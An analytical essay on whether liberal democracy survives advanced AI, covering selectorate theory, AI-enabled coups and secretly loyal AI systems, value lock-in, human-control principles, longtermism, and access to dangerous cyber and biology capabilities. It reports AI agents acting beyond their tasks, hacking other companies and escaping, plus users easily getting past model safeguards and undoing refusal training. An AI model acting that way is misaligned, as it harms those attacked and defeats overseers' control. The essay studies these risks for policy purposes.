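Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, explains how this dependence affects what governments do. The selectorate is everyone who has a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. The coalition is just over half of a large selectorate in a democracy, but it may be only a few generals and party bosses in a dictatorship.

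Suppose a ruler has 100 units to spend and cares only about staying in power. If she spends them on a public good, such as clean water, everyone gets a benefit worth 1. If she spends them on private favours, the coalition of supporters she needs divides the 100 units. With a coalition of 10, favours give each supporter 10, so she chooses favours. With a coalition of 1,000, favours give each supporter only 0.1, so she chooses clean water, which is worth ten times as much to them. At a coalition of 100, the two options are worth the same to each supporter. Even a generous dictator who chose clean water could lose power to a rival who paid the generals.

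The size of the selectorate also affects supporters' loyalty. If any of 10,000 party members could serve in the coalition of 10, a supporter who helps to overthrow the ruler may have only about one chance in a thousand of joining the next coalition, so he has good reason to stay loyal even for a smaller favour.

Goldstein and Salib concede that a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers might need no human coalition at all. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that she could replace workers too. In the example, she would have nobody left to pay, so she could keep all 100 units or give them up for clean water worth 1 to her. She might still fund things she wanted for herself, such as research on ageing or protection from epidemics, but nobody could make her pay for schools. The forum post *on selectorate theory and the narrowing window* predicts that powerful groups would race to secure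 a place in the shrinking coalition, which would speed up the process.

Goldstein and Salib, however, see no obvious reason why democratic leaders would lose their incentive to provide public goods. A leader who has to win an election needs millions of supporters, no matter how many machines the government uses. This holds as long as losing the election means losing power. In December 2024, the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, which machines loyal to the president would not have done, and legislators voted to end martial law within hours.

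Machines built to refuse unlawful orders, however, might have been more reliable than human soldiers. The size of the coalition therefore depends on whose orders the automated forces obey and who can reprogram them. Legislators can set rules for this now, without waiting for a superintelligence that guards democracy. They could also require the army and the police to use systems from different developers, so that a secret loyalty in one system would be less likely to affect both. Forethought warns that such loyalties would be hard to detect.

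### Elections as a promise to share

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer another explanation of why elites accept democracy. In their model, which Goldstein and Salib use, the rich control taxes at first, but the poor can sometimes revolt. The rich would share some wealth to prevent a revolution, but the poor don't expect them to keep sharing once the danger has passed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a revolution would give the poor an average of 30 units a year, after allowing for the damage and the risk of defeat, and that they can organise one only once every ten years. The rich offer them 100 units in that year but have no reason to pay anything in the other nine. Over ten years, the offer is worth 100 to the poor and a revolution is worth 300, so they revolt. If the rich instead give everyone the vote, and the voter with the middle income sets a tax that gives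 the poor 35 a year, the poor get 350 over ten years and have no reason to revolt. The rich accept this because a revolution would cost them more.

The vote makes the promise credible because revoking the vote requires either broad consent or a coup. If AI made revolt impossible, the rulers of a dictatorship would lose this reason to introduce elections. An existing democracy could survive longer, since the rich would still need a coup to escape the tax. But the same AI could make coups easier.

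Goldstein and Salib aren't sure that revolt will become impossible. They mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that new technology may make very destructive weapons cheap, which might give leaders more to fear from ordinary people. Von Knebel also discusses forecasts that autonomous weapons will spread beyond governments within two decades.

The threat of an engineered virus would be a poor substitute for the old threat of revolution. A general strike gives power to demands that many people share, because thousands must agree to take part, whereas a single fanatic could use a virus. A government might well respond to that danger with more surveillance instead of more democracy.

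Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI systems with their own goals might come into conflict with rulers, much as human subjects do. Poor AIs might even want the same redistribution as poor humans. A ruler who depended on such AIs would have a winning coalition again, but it would be made of machines, and people would benefit only when the machines wanted the same things as people.

### Could one set of values become permanent?

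Dictators die, and their successors often change course. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could prevent such changes. An institution run by AI could store an exact record of its goals, keep many copies of it and replace any system that drifted from those goals. Its values could then last far longer than any human government has.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance". Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has met this description. They also doubt that groups with different values would agree to create such an institution, since elections, contracts and laws already let them make commitments without giving up all power to change their minds. Goldstein and Salib think the likelihood of lock-in depends on how a dominant institution could emerge,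 a question Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly set aside.

That is a fair criticism, but the historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who has tried to conquer the world has needed human soldiers and officials, who grew tired, demanded rewards and changed sides. Lock-in could also be a disaster without covering the whole world. If a dozen dictators each had a loyal AI army and none could safely invade another, their subjects could be trapped for centuries.

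### What would settle it

The argument from force would get weaker if rivals kept matching the leading lab's best model in less time than AI takes to double in capability. It would get much stronger if one lab got several doublings ahead, especially if that lab also held a large share of the world's compute. Outsiders may not notice such a lead, because a lab can use its best model internally without releasing it. The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside each lab could measure the gap.

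To test the argument from bargaining power, Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of revenue in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They think the intelligence curse will be taking hold when these countries' budgets look more like those of Norway or Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. But Norway treats its people very well, so revenue alone is a poor measure.

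A more informative test would be what happens to the first large groups whose work loses its value. If they win generous support and keep it through several elections, that will favour Goldstein and Salib's view, whereas benefits that shrink as the groups grow will favour that of Kulveit and colleagues. Evidence about protest also matters. Carvalho cites research finding that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that unrest then fell.

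Good news in the early years would be fairly weak evidence about later ones, because most people will still have jobs and governments will still need them. Armed forces deserve the closest attention, because voters who can reverse a bad tax law at the next election may be unable to reverse anything once the army consists of machines that obey one person.

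## The case for putting other values first

Dickens fears that superintelligence will end liberal democracy, while Goldstein and Salib think liberal democracy can survive, but all three want it to. Other critics would put something else ahead of liberal values even if those values were secure. They include Catholics, democrats, a large software company and philosophers who consider the future over millions of years.

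### A good life as well as a free one

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Catechism of the Catholic Church teaches that people become freer the more they do what is good, whereas Berlin understood freedom as having options that others do not block. By the Catechism's standard, a man who spends every evening with a flattering chatbot may be losing his freedom, even though nobody has restricted his options.

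People without religious beliefs can share this worry. In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank known mainly for defending free markets, launched a council to consider it. The institute's *AI Ethics Council* lists technical experts, philosophers, lawyers and theologians among the council's 19 members. M. Anthony Mills, who leads the council, said the members work in different and sometimes opposing traditions, according to Catholic World Report's *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*.

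In *Offloading Ourselves*, the council's founding document, the theologian Brian Boyd assumes that people become what they repeatedly do, and that nobody can act well without some vision of their own good. He contrasts Zuckerberg's view of knowledge with that of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery. Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with colleagues and competitors. Douglass said at the founding of a school in 1894 that denying people education denied them the means of freedom. A pupil whose glasses supply every answer has the advantage Zuckerberg described, but she may never develop the judgement Douglass had in mind.

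The argument is most serious where an AI shapes the standards its user would judge it by. Altman has said it would be bad if ChatGPT nudged people away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it". Boyd answers that people who rely on it heavily will also rely on it to define their well-being. He cites Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that roughly one in every few thousand had the potential for severe disempowerment, where the AI fundamentally compromises a person's own judgement. Mild cases occurred in about 1 in 60. If a billion people each had one conversation a day, that would be about 17 million mild cases daily. A liberal who measures success by whether people get what they choose would count many of these cases as successes.

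Mill thought that people develop judgement only by making choices, and wrote that anyone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". So liberals have their own reasons to resist an AI that makes people's choices for them. They can also address many of the problems Boyd describes without an official theory of the good life. One of his examples is a Louisiana prisoner, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, who lost his parole hearing because an algorithm scored him as too risky, and nothing he did in prison could change the score. A right to be heard by a person would fix that, whatever the prisoner or the parole board believes about human flourishing.

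Adults who know what they are choosing are a harder case. Boyd retells a conversation between Celeste, a twice-divorced woman of 66, and her son Ernie about her boyfriend, a chatbot called Max. Ernie thinks that love grows through disagreement and compromise. Celeste agrees that children need to learn this, but says that Max is perfect for lonely people of her age. Ernie may be right about love, but a law against companion chatbots would take Max away from her because of a view she has considered and rejected.

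Outsiders also misjudge what a technology does to someone's life. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student, writes that delivery robots freed her from depending on other people's kindness for every meal, and that she still goes out to eat with her friends. Boyd welcomes this and doesn't propose banning the robots, but he wonders whether society will come to value helping people less. The founding document takes no position on which vision of flourishing is right or how society should respond to AI. Nineteen people from opposing traditions would have trouble agreeing on either, though liberals can fairly point out that whole countries have the same trouble.

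Defenders of liberal governance still need to answer Boyd's point about habits. If the government takes no view on how people should live, companies will continue to shape their lives. Rules against manipulating users would help, but someone has to decide when a charming chatbot becomes manipulative, which is difficult without some idea of what friendship is for.

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* argues against liberals who want the state to leave business alone. These liberals usually warn that regulation leads to a government that remakes society from above. But many people in the AI industry believe they may be building what Bostrom called a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If they are right, leaving the industry alone would produce the top-down control these liberals fear.

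The essay's main example is Dean Ball, who has written that AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to allow new kinds of civilisation. He finds the idea intriguing as a classical liberal and frightening as a conservative. Ball replied that he doesn't expect a singleton and that the Industrial Revolution is a better precedent. That revolution also changed the world in ways people did not choose, and it ended well, though he thinks a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it.

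Compact identifies a weakness in any form of liberalism concerned only with government power. People in the republican tradition, who object to uncontrolled power whoever holds it, can accept the whole argument and remain liberals. Ball has already moved some way towards this view by making an exception for catastrophic risks.

### Who should write the list

Some democrats could accept all of Zuckerberg's values and still object to his choosing them. If a billion people use an agent whose limits one company sets, the company's values will affect them much as a law does, but they can't vote the company out. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John P. Nelson argues that AI policy should start instead from public values, the goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses even when they disagree about how to reach them. American drug and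 car-safety regulators grew out of such values, after widespread dismay at quack medicines and road deaths.

Nelson reports that the policy scholar Barry Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens. Nelson and Bozeman have also drawn up a list of nine public values for judging new technologies. Three of Zuckerberg's four values closely match values in both the survey and the list.

| Zuckerberg's value | Closest matches in Bozeman's survey | Closest match among the nine values |
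|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Physical liberty, freedom of religion (both over 90%) | Civil liberties |
| Open inquiry | Freedom of speech (over 90%) | Civil liberties |
| Free enterprise | Economic opportunity (over 80%), in part | Widely shared prosperity, in part |
| Equal opportunity | Equal access to civil rights, gender equality (both over 90%) | Equal rights |

Free enterprise is the exception because it is a method, while opportunity and prosperity are results it may not deliver. Someone could want both results but prefer to get them from a publicly owned AI company. The public lists also include many values that Zuckerberg's sentence leaves out. More than 90% of Bozeman's respondents supported physical safety, and more than 80% supported privacy and access to health care. The nine values include democratic governance, the rule of law, national security and environmental health.

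Agreement this broad is easier to get in a survey than in a legislature. A respondent can support both free speech and physical safety without deciding whether a chatbot should explain how nerve agents work. Nelson recognises this, noting that everyone favours fairness until they have to say what is fair in college admissions. He wants citizens to learn about a technology and discuss it together before anyone asks for their priorities. AI might help with that. Boyd describes the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind tool that used the opinions of thousands of people in Britain on subjects like Brexit to write group statements showing where opponents agreed. Whoever trained such a tool would have some influence over what the public appeared to think.

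Liberals can reply that some values can't wait for a public decision, because without them the decision wouldn't be fair. A vote on whether to allow criticism of the government means little if critics had to keep quiet during the campaign. Protecting minorities can't wait either. Most of Bozeman's respondents supported it in principle, but it matters most when a majority doesn't want to do it. Zuckerberg and the abolitionists were also free to publish their lists without asking anybody.

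But this defends his right to propose values, while the democratic objection is to his power to build them into a product that billions of people use. If that decision were made democratically, it would be unclear which public should make it. Bozeman surveyed Americans, but most of Meta's users live elsewhere. Letting each country set the limits for agents used within its borders would give Norwegians rules they had voted for, but it would leave people in dictatorships with rules chosen by their ruler.

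### Human control above everything else

Microsoft has put human control first, a value that isn't on Zuckerberg's list. When the company formed a superintelligence team in November 2025, the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

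In September 2026 Microsoft published the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page draft meant to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links the draft to growing concern across the industry. THE Journal reported that month that the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

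The best reason for this ranking is that people can correct most other mistakes later. A country that restricts business too much can repeal the restrictions next year, but if it loses control of its AI systems, it may no longer be able to decide anything, including how free its people should be. Popper similarly valued elections because they let people remove bad governments without violence.

Putting control first has drawbacks. Suppose a hospital's patient records go down at night and its AI agent could restore them only with a password that nobody has authorised it to use. An agent that followed Microsoft's draft would leave the records down and call a human. That is probably the right rule, since nobody wants agents deciding for themselves when a password is off limits, but on some nights a patient will be harmed as a result. Companies that follow the rule might also lose customers to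 those whose agents are less careful.

Governments have also backed the principle that humans should control AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

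A British prime minister and a Chinese president can both endorse human control of AI. Neither wants to take orders from a machine, and because the principle doesn't specify which humans should be in control, each can read it as support for the people who already govern his country. Even a coup can satisfy the principle. In Dickens's hypothetical example, the head of a DARPA project keeps AI under human control throughout his coup.

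This vagueness is useful in a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measures to prevent an accidental nuclear war without agreeing about elections, and an AI that escaped everyone's control would threaten China as much as the United States. So governments should take the agreement they can get, but it can't replace the liberal values.

The word "control" is also vague. Boyd cites reports that operators of Maven, an American military targeting system, have too little time to check the AI's information. A treaty could therefore require a human to approve every strike and still leave the decision to software.

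Liberals would want to separate the power to stop a machine from the power to make it act. An AI soldier that always halts when an authorised person tells it to, but refuses an order to fire on parliament, remains under control in the sense that matters for safety. Parliament wouldn't be completely safe, since someone planning a coup could switch off the machines guarding it. To prevent that, the law would need to divide the power to stop them among several people who don't answer to each other.

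### Would a rich, free society be good enough?

Longtermists hold that improving the far future should be a key moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the longtermists William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague, argue against a view they call "easygoing liberalism". As Goldstein and Salib describe this view, the future is mostly great if it has about ten times as many people as today, all richer and freer than people in rich countries are now. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a future could fall far short of the best one available, even though most people would be delighted with it.

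One reason to put other values first is how large a future civilisation could be. Our galaxy has tens of billions of stars. If good lives add up, so that two equally happy planets are twice as good as one, then a paradise on a single planet would have a billionth of the value of a civilisation with a billion such planets. Many people reject this reasoning because they think a flourishing Earth is close to ideal and that further planets would add little.

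The other reason also applies to people who don't care about size. A society can be rich and free and still make a terrible moral mistake without noticing. Many free citizens of the early United States thought their republic was the best in the world while they held other people as slaves. A future society might be just as mistaken about animals, or about digital minds if these can suffer, and one such mistake could cancel most of the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the things that make a future good may multiply instead of adding up. If there are five of them and a society gets each one 70% right, multiplying them gives only 17% of the possible value, while averaging them gives 70%.

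Liberals can answer that free societies find and correct their mistakes. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a libertarian review in Reason of an earlier book by MacAskill, notes that his main example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery, which religious dissenters began to campaign for in the eighteenth century. MacAskill also praises free speech and fairly free migration, which let better ideas and better societies attract people. The reviewer credits liberal institutions with much of this progress. That is fair for free speech, but property law also protected slave owners for generations.

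MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral truths they would rather not learn. Goldstein and Salib reply that people who avoid them suffer for it. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there, while one who goes out to preach may change his own mind. This has been roughly true so far, but AI could let a sect live comfortably in isolation by growing its food, teaching its children and defending its borders, so that it never had to listen to outsiders.

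Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a good future depends much on moral progress. They think markets raise welfare even when traders are selfish. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees, and assumes that a good future needs at least some powerful agents who care about what is good. Markets have a poor record of helping those who can't buy anything. For example, a selfish population with perfect markets would produce cheap meat efficiently, and the chickens couldn't pay for better treatment.

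### Viatopia and the long reflection

Nobody knows in detail what the best future would be like, so MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a good intermediate position from which society can steer itself towards a wonderful outcome. He suggests that its features include material abundance, scientific knowledge, peace, low catastrophic risk and better collective decisions, and most liberals would be happy with all of them. Under his more demanding formal definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of being guaranteed the best feasible outcome.

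Goldstein and Salib use an example to argue against the threshold. In one plan, a small group of people with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This plan has a 20% chance of bringing 50% of the possible value. The other plan keeps markets and democracy and is certain to bring 45%. The first plan's expected value is 10%, so the liberal plan is more than four times as good, but only the first plan has any chance of reaching the threshold. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which plan a viatopian should choose, or whether the answer would change if the liberal plan were certain to bring only 15%.

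They are right that maximising the chance of crossing a threshold can be disastrous, but MacAskill's definition doesn't imply that we should do so. It is based on expected value, and a society that starts on the first plan has an expected value of 10%, so it is even further from being a viatopia than the liberal one.

The example also can't show that liberalism is the better bet in reality, because Goldstein and Salib made up the numbers. If the liberal future were certain to bring 15%, seizing power would be the better gamble once its chance of success passed 30%, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the liberal figure might be low. The result also depends on what happens after a failed coup, which the example values at zero. If failure left the liberal society unharmed, seizing power would be worth 10% plus 80% of 45%, or 46%, narrowly more than the liberal plan's 45%. But few people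 planning a coup can guarantee that failure would do no harm, and a failed dictatorship could well be worth less than zero.

Goldstein and Salib favour liberal institutions because they expect them to produce the most value, so their argument would support the virtuous dictators if someone proved that the dictators would do better. Liberals who think people have a right to govern themselves would still reject the dictators.

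MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have also proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then works out what a good future would be. MacAskill thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies grow, and that growth transforms them. At 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years. They wonder whether anyone could hold a long reflection without banning AI development or the settlement of space.

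MacAskill can reply that only irreversible steps would have to wait. People could cure diseases and build cities during the reflection, as long as nobody launched a colony ship. But for centuries, somebody would have to stop every country and company from launching one. An authority able to do that would have the kind of arbitrary power that republican theorists fear, and whoever ran it might decide that the reflection should never end.

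A superintelligence might do the reflecting instead, and get through the equivalent of millions of years of human thought in an hour. If most people found its conclusions repugnant, society would have to either obey them or treat them as one more contribution to public debate. Goldstein and Salib prefer debate but suspect that the AI would struggle to convince anyone. It is at least as likely that the AI would succeed, since an AI capable of that much thought about ethics could presumably also learn to persuade people, and voters might accept its conclusions without being able to tell whether the arguments were sound.

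### The freedom of people who don't exist yet

Schmidt argues that longtermists should be liberals, particularly because they are so uncertain about both the facts and morality. A parent who doesn't know whether her child will become a farmer or a violinist is wiser to give the child money and an education than a tractor. People today know far less about what anyone will want in a thousand years, so it makes sense to leave future generations able to pursue many different aims. Committing them to one generation's idea of the best possible world would be reckless.

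Schmidt counts people as free to do something only if they are able to do it. Extinction or permanent poverty would therefore destroy freedom even if no one interfered with anybody. He gives extra weight to gains for people with the least freedom, so a future with a few emperors and billions of subjects would score badly even if the emperors could do almost anything.

Schmidt's view can justify limiting freedom today. Germany's constitutional court overturned part of a climate law because it postponed too much of the cut in emissions, which would have forced people to give up far more freedom later. Similar reasoning could support a law against building an AI that nobody could ever switch off. Schmidt expects that measures to protect future freedom will usually protect present freedom too, so the sacrifices should seldom be extreme. But longtermists have estimated that a hundred trillion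 people, or vastly more, may live in the future. If only the total amount of freedom mattered, their interests could outweigh almost anything that people alive today might want. Schmidt allows that freedom may also be something to respect in each person, which would rule out severe violations even for a large future gain.

Measuring freedom raises Boyd's question again. Schmidt assumes that better options add more to a person's freedom than worse ones, since a choice among a thousand identical chatbots isn't worth much. But he needs some standard of value to say which options are better. Liberals can keep that standard thin by counting things that nearly everyone needs, such as health, knowledge and the ability to leave. A Catholic would add the ability to know God, and MacAskill might add the ability to settle a billion planets.

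## Liberty and the question of who may use dangerous AI capabilities

Both sides in the argument over dangerous AI capabilities appeal to liberty. One side thinks adults should be free to use the most powerful tools, and that any company or government that can decide who gets them already has too much power. The other thinks people aren't free if any stranger could shut down their hospital or start an epidemic, so some capabilities should be available only to some users. Few people hold either view without exceptions. Zuckerberg, who wants power spread widely so that people can check one another, still accepts safety limits, and many of his critics would restrict only a few capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens.

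### What the harm principle allows

Mill's harm principle rules out keeping an AI from adults for their own good, but it allows society to stop them using one to hurt others. The principle is hard to apply when attackers and defenders want the same tool. An AI that finds flaws in a hospital's software is as useful to the technician who repairs them as to the criminal who wants a ransom. A ban would mostly restrict people who would never have harmed anybody. It could also cause harm, because the technician might miss a flaw that the criminal finds without AI.

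How much restriction the principle can justify depends heavily on how bad a single misuse could be. Societies let almost any adult buy a kitchen knife, because a murderer with a knife can kill only a few people before someone stops him. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers the opposite extreme by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (mostly good) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Luckily, nuclear weapons need rare materials and a lot of industry. If anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery, somebody among billions would have made one.

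Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless governments get much better at cooperating with each other and at stopping individuals from doing terrible things. To show what stopping individuals might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that software monitors all day. He doesn't propose this for today's world, but in a world where anybody might use a private moment to prepare a massacre, even the harm principle would allow it.

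Liberals who find the hypothesis plausible have a strong reason to restrict a black ball early, since limiting one technology takes away much less freedom than watching everyone. Those who don't can point out that rulers have often called things they disliked threats to civilisation. So it matters a good deal whether any AI capability is close to being a black ball.

### A billion users or a million

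Suppose a billion people can use some capability. Each year one in ten million of them attempts mass harm, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. That makes 100 attempts and one expected success a year. If only a million people can use it, the expected numbers fall to 0.1 attempts and 0.001 successes. To match restriction on this measure, wide access would have to improve defence enough to cut each attempt's chance of success a thousandfold, from 1% to 0.001%.

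A software update can sometimes do that for a particular flaw, but it is hard to think of anything that would do it for viruses.

The example leaves out the benefits of wide access. If they included medical advances that saved 50,000 lives a year, and a successful attack killed 10,000 people on average, wide access would save more people than the attacks killed, even if defence never improved. If an attack killed ten million, the deaths would far exceed the lives saved.

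Restriction also fails to keep out every attacker. If ten of the 100 would-be attackers gained access through stolen accounts, the expected number of successes under restriction would be about 0.1, and wide access would need to make defence only ten times better to match that. If all 100 could download an equally good model elsewhere, restriction would burden honest users without stopping any attackers.

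The people who keep access may abuse it too. Vetting can screen out criminals but not an intelligence officer whose superiors order him to read the opposition's email. A count of successful attacks would not include this kind of harm.

Finally, some attackers would have succeeded without AI. If each of them already had a 0.8% chance with a search engine, AI would account for only 0.2 of the one expected success. Researchers call this extra help "uplift", and they have measured it quite differently for hacking and for biology.

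### What AI can do in a cyberattack

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated corporate networks called cyber ranges. One range requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but OpenAI released one within weeks.

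Open-weight models are fairly close behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate draws on 70 short tasks as well as the ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, by February, the length of the cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best models can.

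In a December test of hacking ability, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi's weights in November, while Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and keeps it under tight control. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed one cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest range, but two newer OpenAI models have.

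Because the AI can carry out these attacks itself, an attacker with $42 may not need to learn much, so it matters less how well AI teaches beginners. Still, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) reports a case study in which AI agents made hacking exercises easier for novices to start by giving them structure and guidance.

Real networks are harder to attack than these ranges, which had no human defenders. Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest that good defences still work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in various targets but did not break into fully hardened ones.

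AI also helps people build those defences. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. Meta points out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident this summer. That is evidence for wide access, since a company under attack can't wait for someone to approve its application. But a bank with a large security team can use such tools the same day, while a small clinic may have nobody to run them, so AI could make the best-defended organisations safer and leave the worst-defended ones more exposed.

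### What AI can do for a would-be bioterrorist

AI helps novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than it has so far with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, though, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks.

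*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best laboratory evidence. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. They spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working without guidance on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. With AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% without it. Participants with AI got further through most of the individual steps, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced their chances or more than doubled them.

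This result is reassuring about the average beginner using the models of 2025, but not about much else. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By the usual statistical standards, it would have needed more than 400 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%. Novices are also not the most worrying users. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. It also cites two earlier studies, by OpenAI and RAND, that found no significant uplift in planning attacks, but those tested much older models.

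Developers of open-weight models have begun to run their own trials. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to recreate a historic pandemic virus. Ten used Reflection's model Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, while one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial had no comparison group working without AI. The highest score also matters more than the typical score if a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe.

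Reflection released Beam because it judged that the model adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open models. This "marginal risk" test is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public. But risk can grow without limit if developers apply the test repeatedly. If each new model were 5% more dangerous than the last and every developer called the increase immaterial, the danger would double after about 15 releases. All 13 open models in Reflection's comparison already beat the expert reference score on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens.

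### Harm that no user intended

In 2026, AI agents at several companies acted outside the tasks people had given them. By August, models had hacked other companies at least three times, according to Chan and Ortutay. Vetting users for bad intentions would not have prevented these incidents, because nobody involved intended harm.

Spreading access doesn't obviously help either. Suppose an agent seriously oversteps its instructions once in every ten million tasks. If a billion people each gave their agents ten tasks a day, there would be 1,000 incidents daily, compared with one among a million users. Wide use would also reveal the fault sooner, and people with their own AI defences might limit the damage, but these benefits only make it easier to clean up afterwards or fix the next version.

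In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, written for a new OpenAI team he joined, Ball (2026) accepts that some risks don't begin with malicious people. He argues that pretending decentralisation solves every problem means ignoring dangers that should by now be clear. This is a notable concession, because his one exception to opposing AI regulation had covered only misuse by people.

Restricting the public wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping, so the restriction has to apply to the lab. Platformer reports that OpenAI paused some internal work with its Astra model until that work met stricter security requirements, and that this was the first time an AI company had publicly said it was limiting its own use of a model. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models, but the developer of an open-weight model could shut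 down only its own copies.

### Five ways to share a dangerous capability

Liberals can put their principles into practice in several ways, which differ in what they restrict and whom they trust.

| Approach | What it restricts | Whom it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Full release on the company's computers | Requests that the company's filters block | The company, and any user its filters miss |
| Open weights | Nothing, once the model is out | Everyone who can run the model |
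| Staged access, defenders first | Everyone else's use, for a few months | The defenders, and whoever chooses them |
| Identity checks | Anonymous use of the most dangerous abilities | Whoever checks identities and keeps the records |
| Liability after the fact | Nothing in advance | The courts, and users' fear of them |

Open weights give users the most independence, which also means that no provider can monitor use, ban a user or recall the model. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the high-risk biology requests in Reflection's comparison, the highest rate among the 13 models. But someone with the weights and some skill can often undo that training.

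Staged access works when defenders can finish their repairs before everyone else gets similar capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders early use of their best hacking models, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a project worth over $100 million that Anthropic set up to secure critical software. A head start of four to seven months is long for a browser maker but short for a hospital that must test every update on its equipment. It is probably too short for biology, since even the first Covid vaccines took about 11 months to reach the public. Whoever chooses the defenders is also unlikely to include a small foreign clinic.

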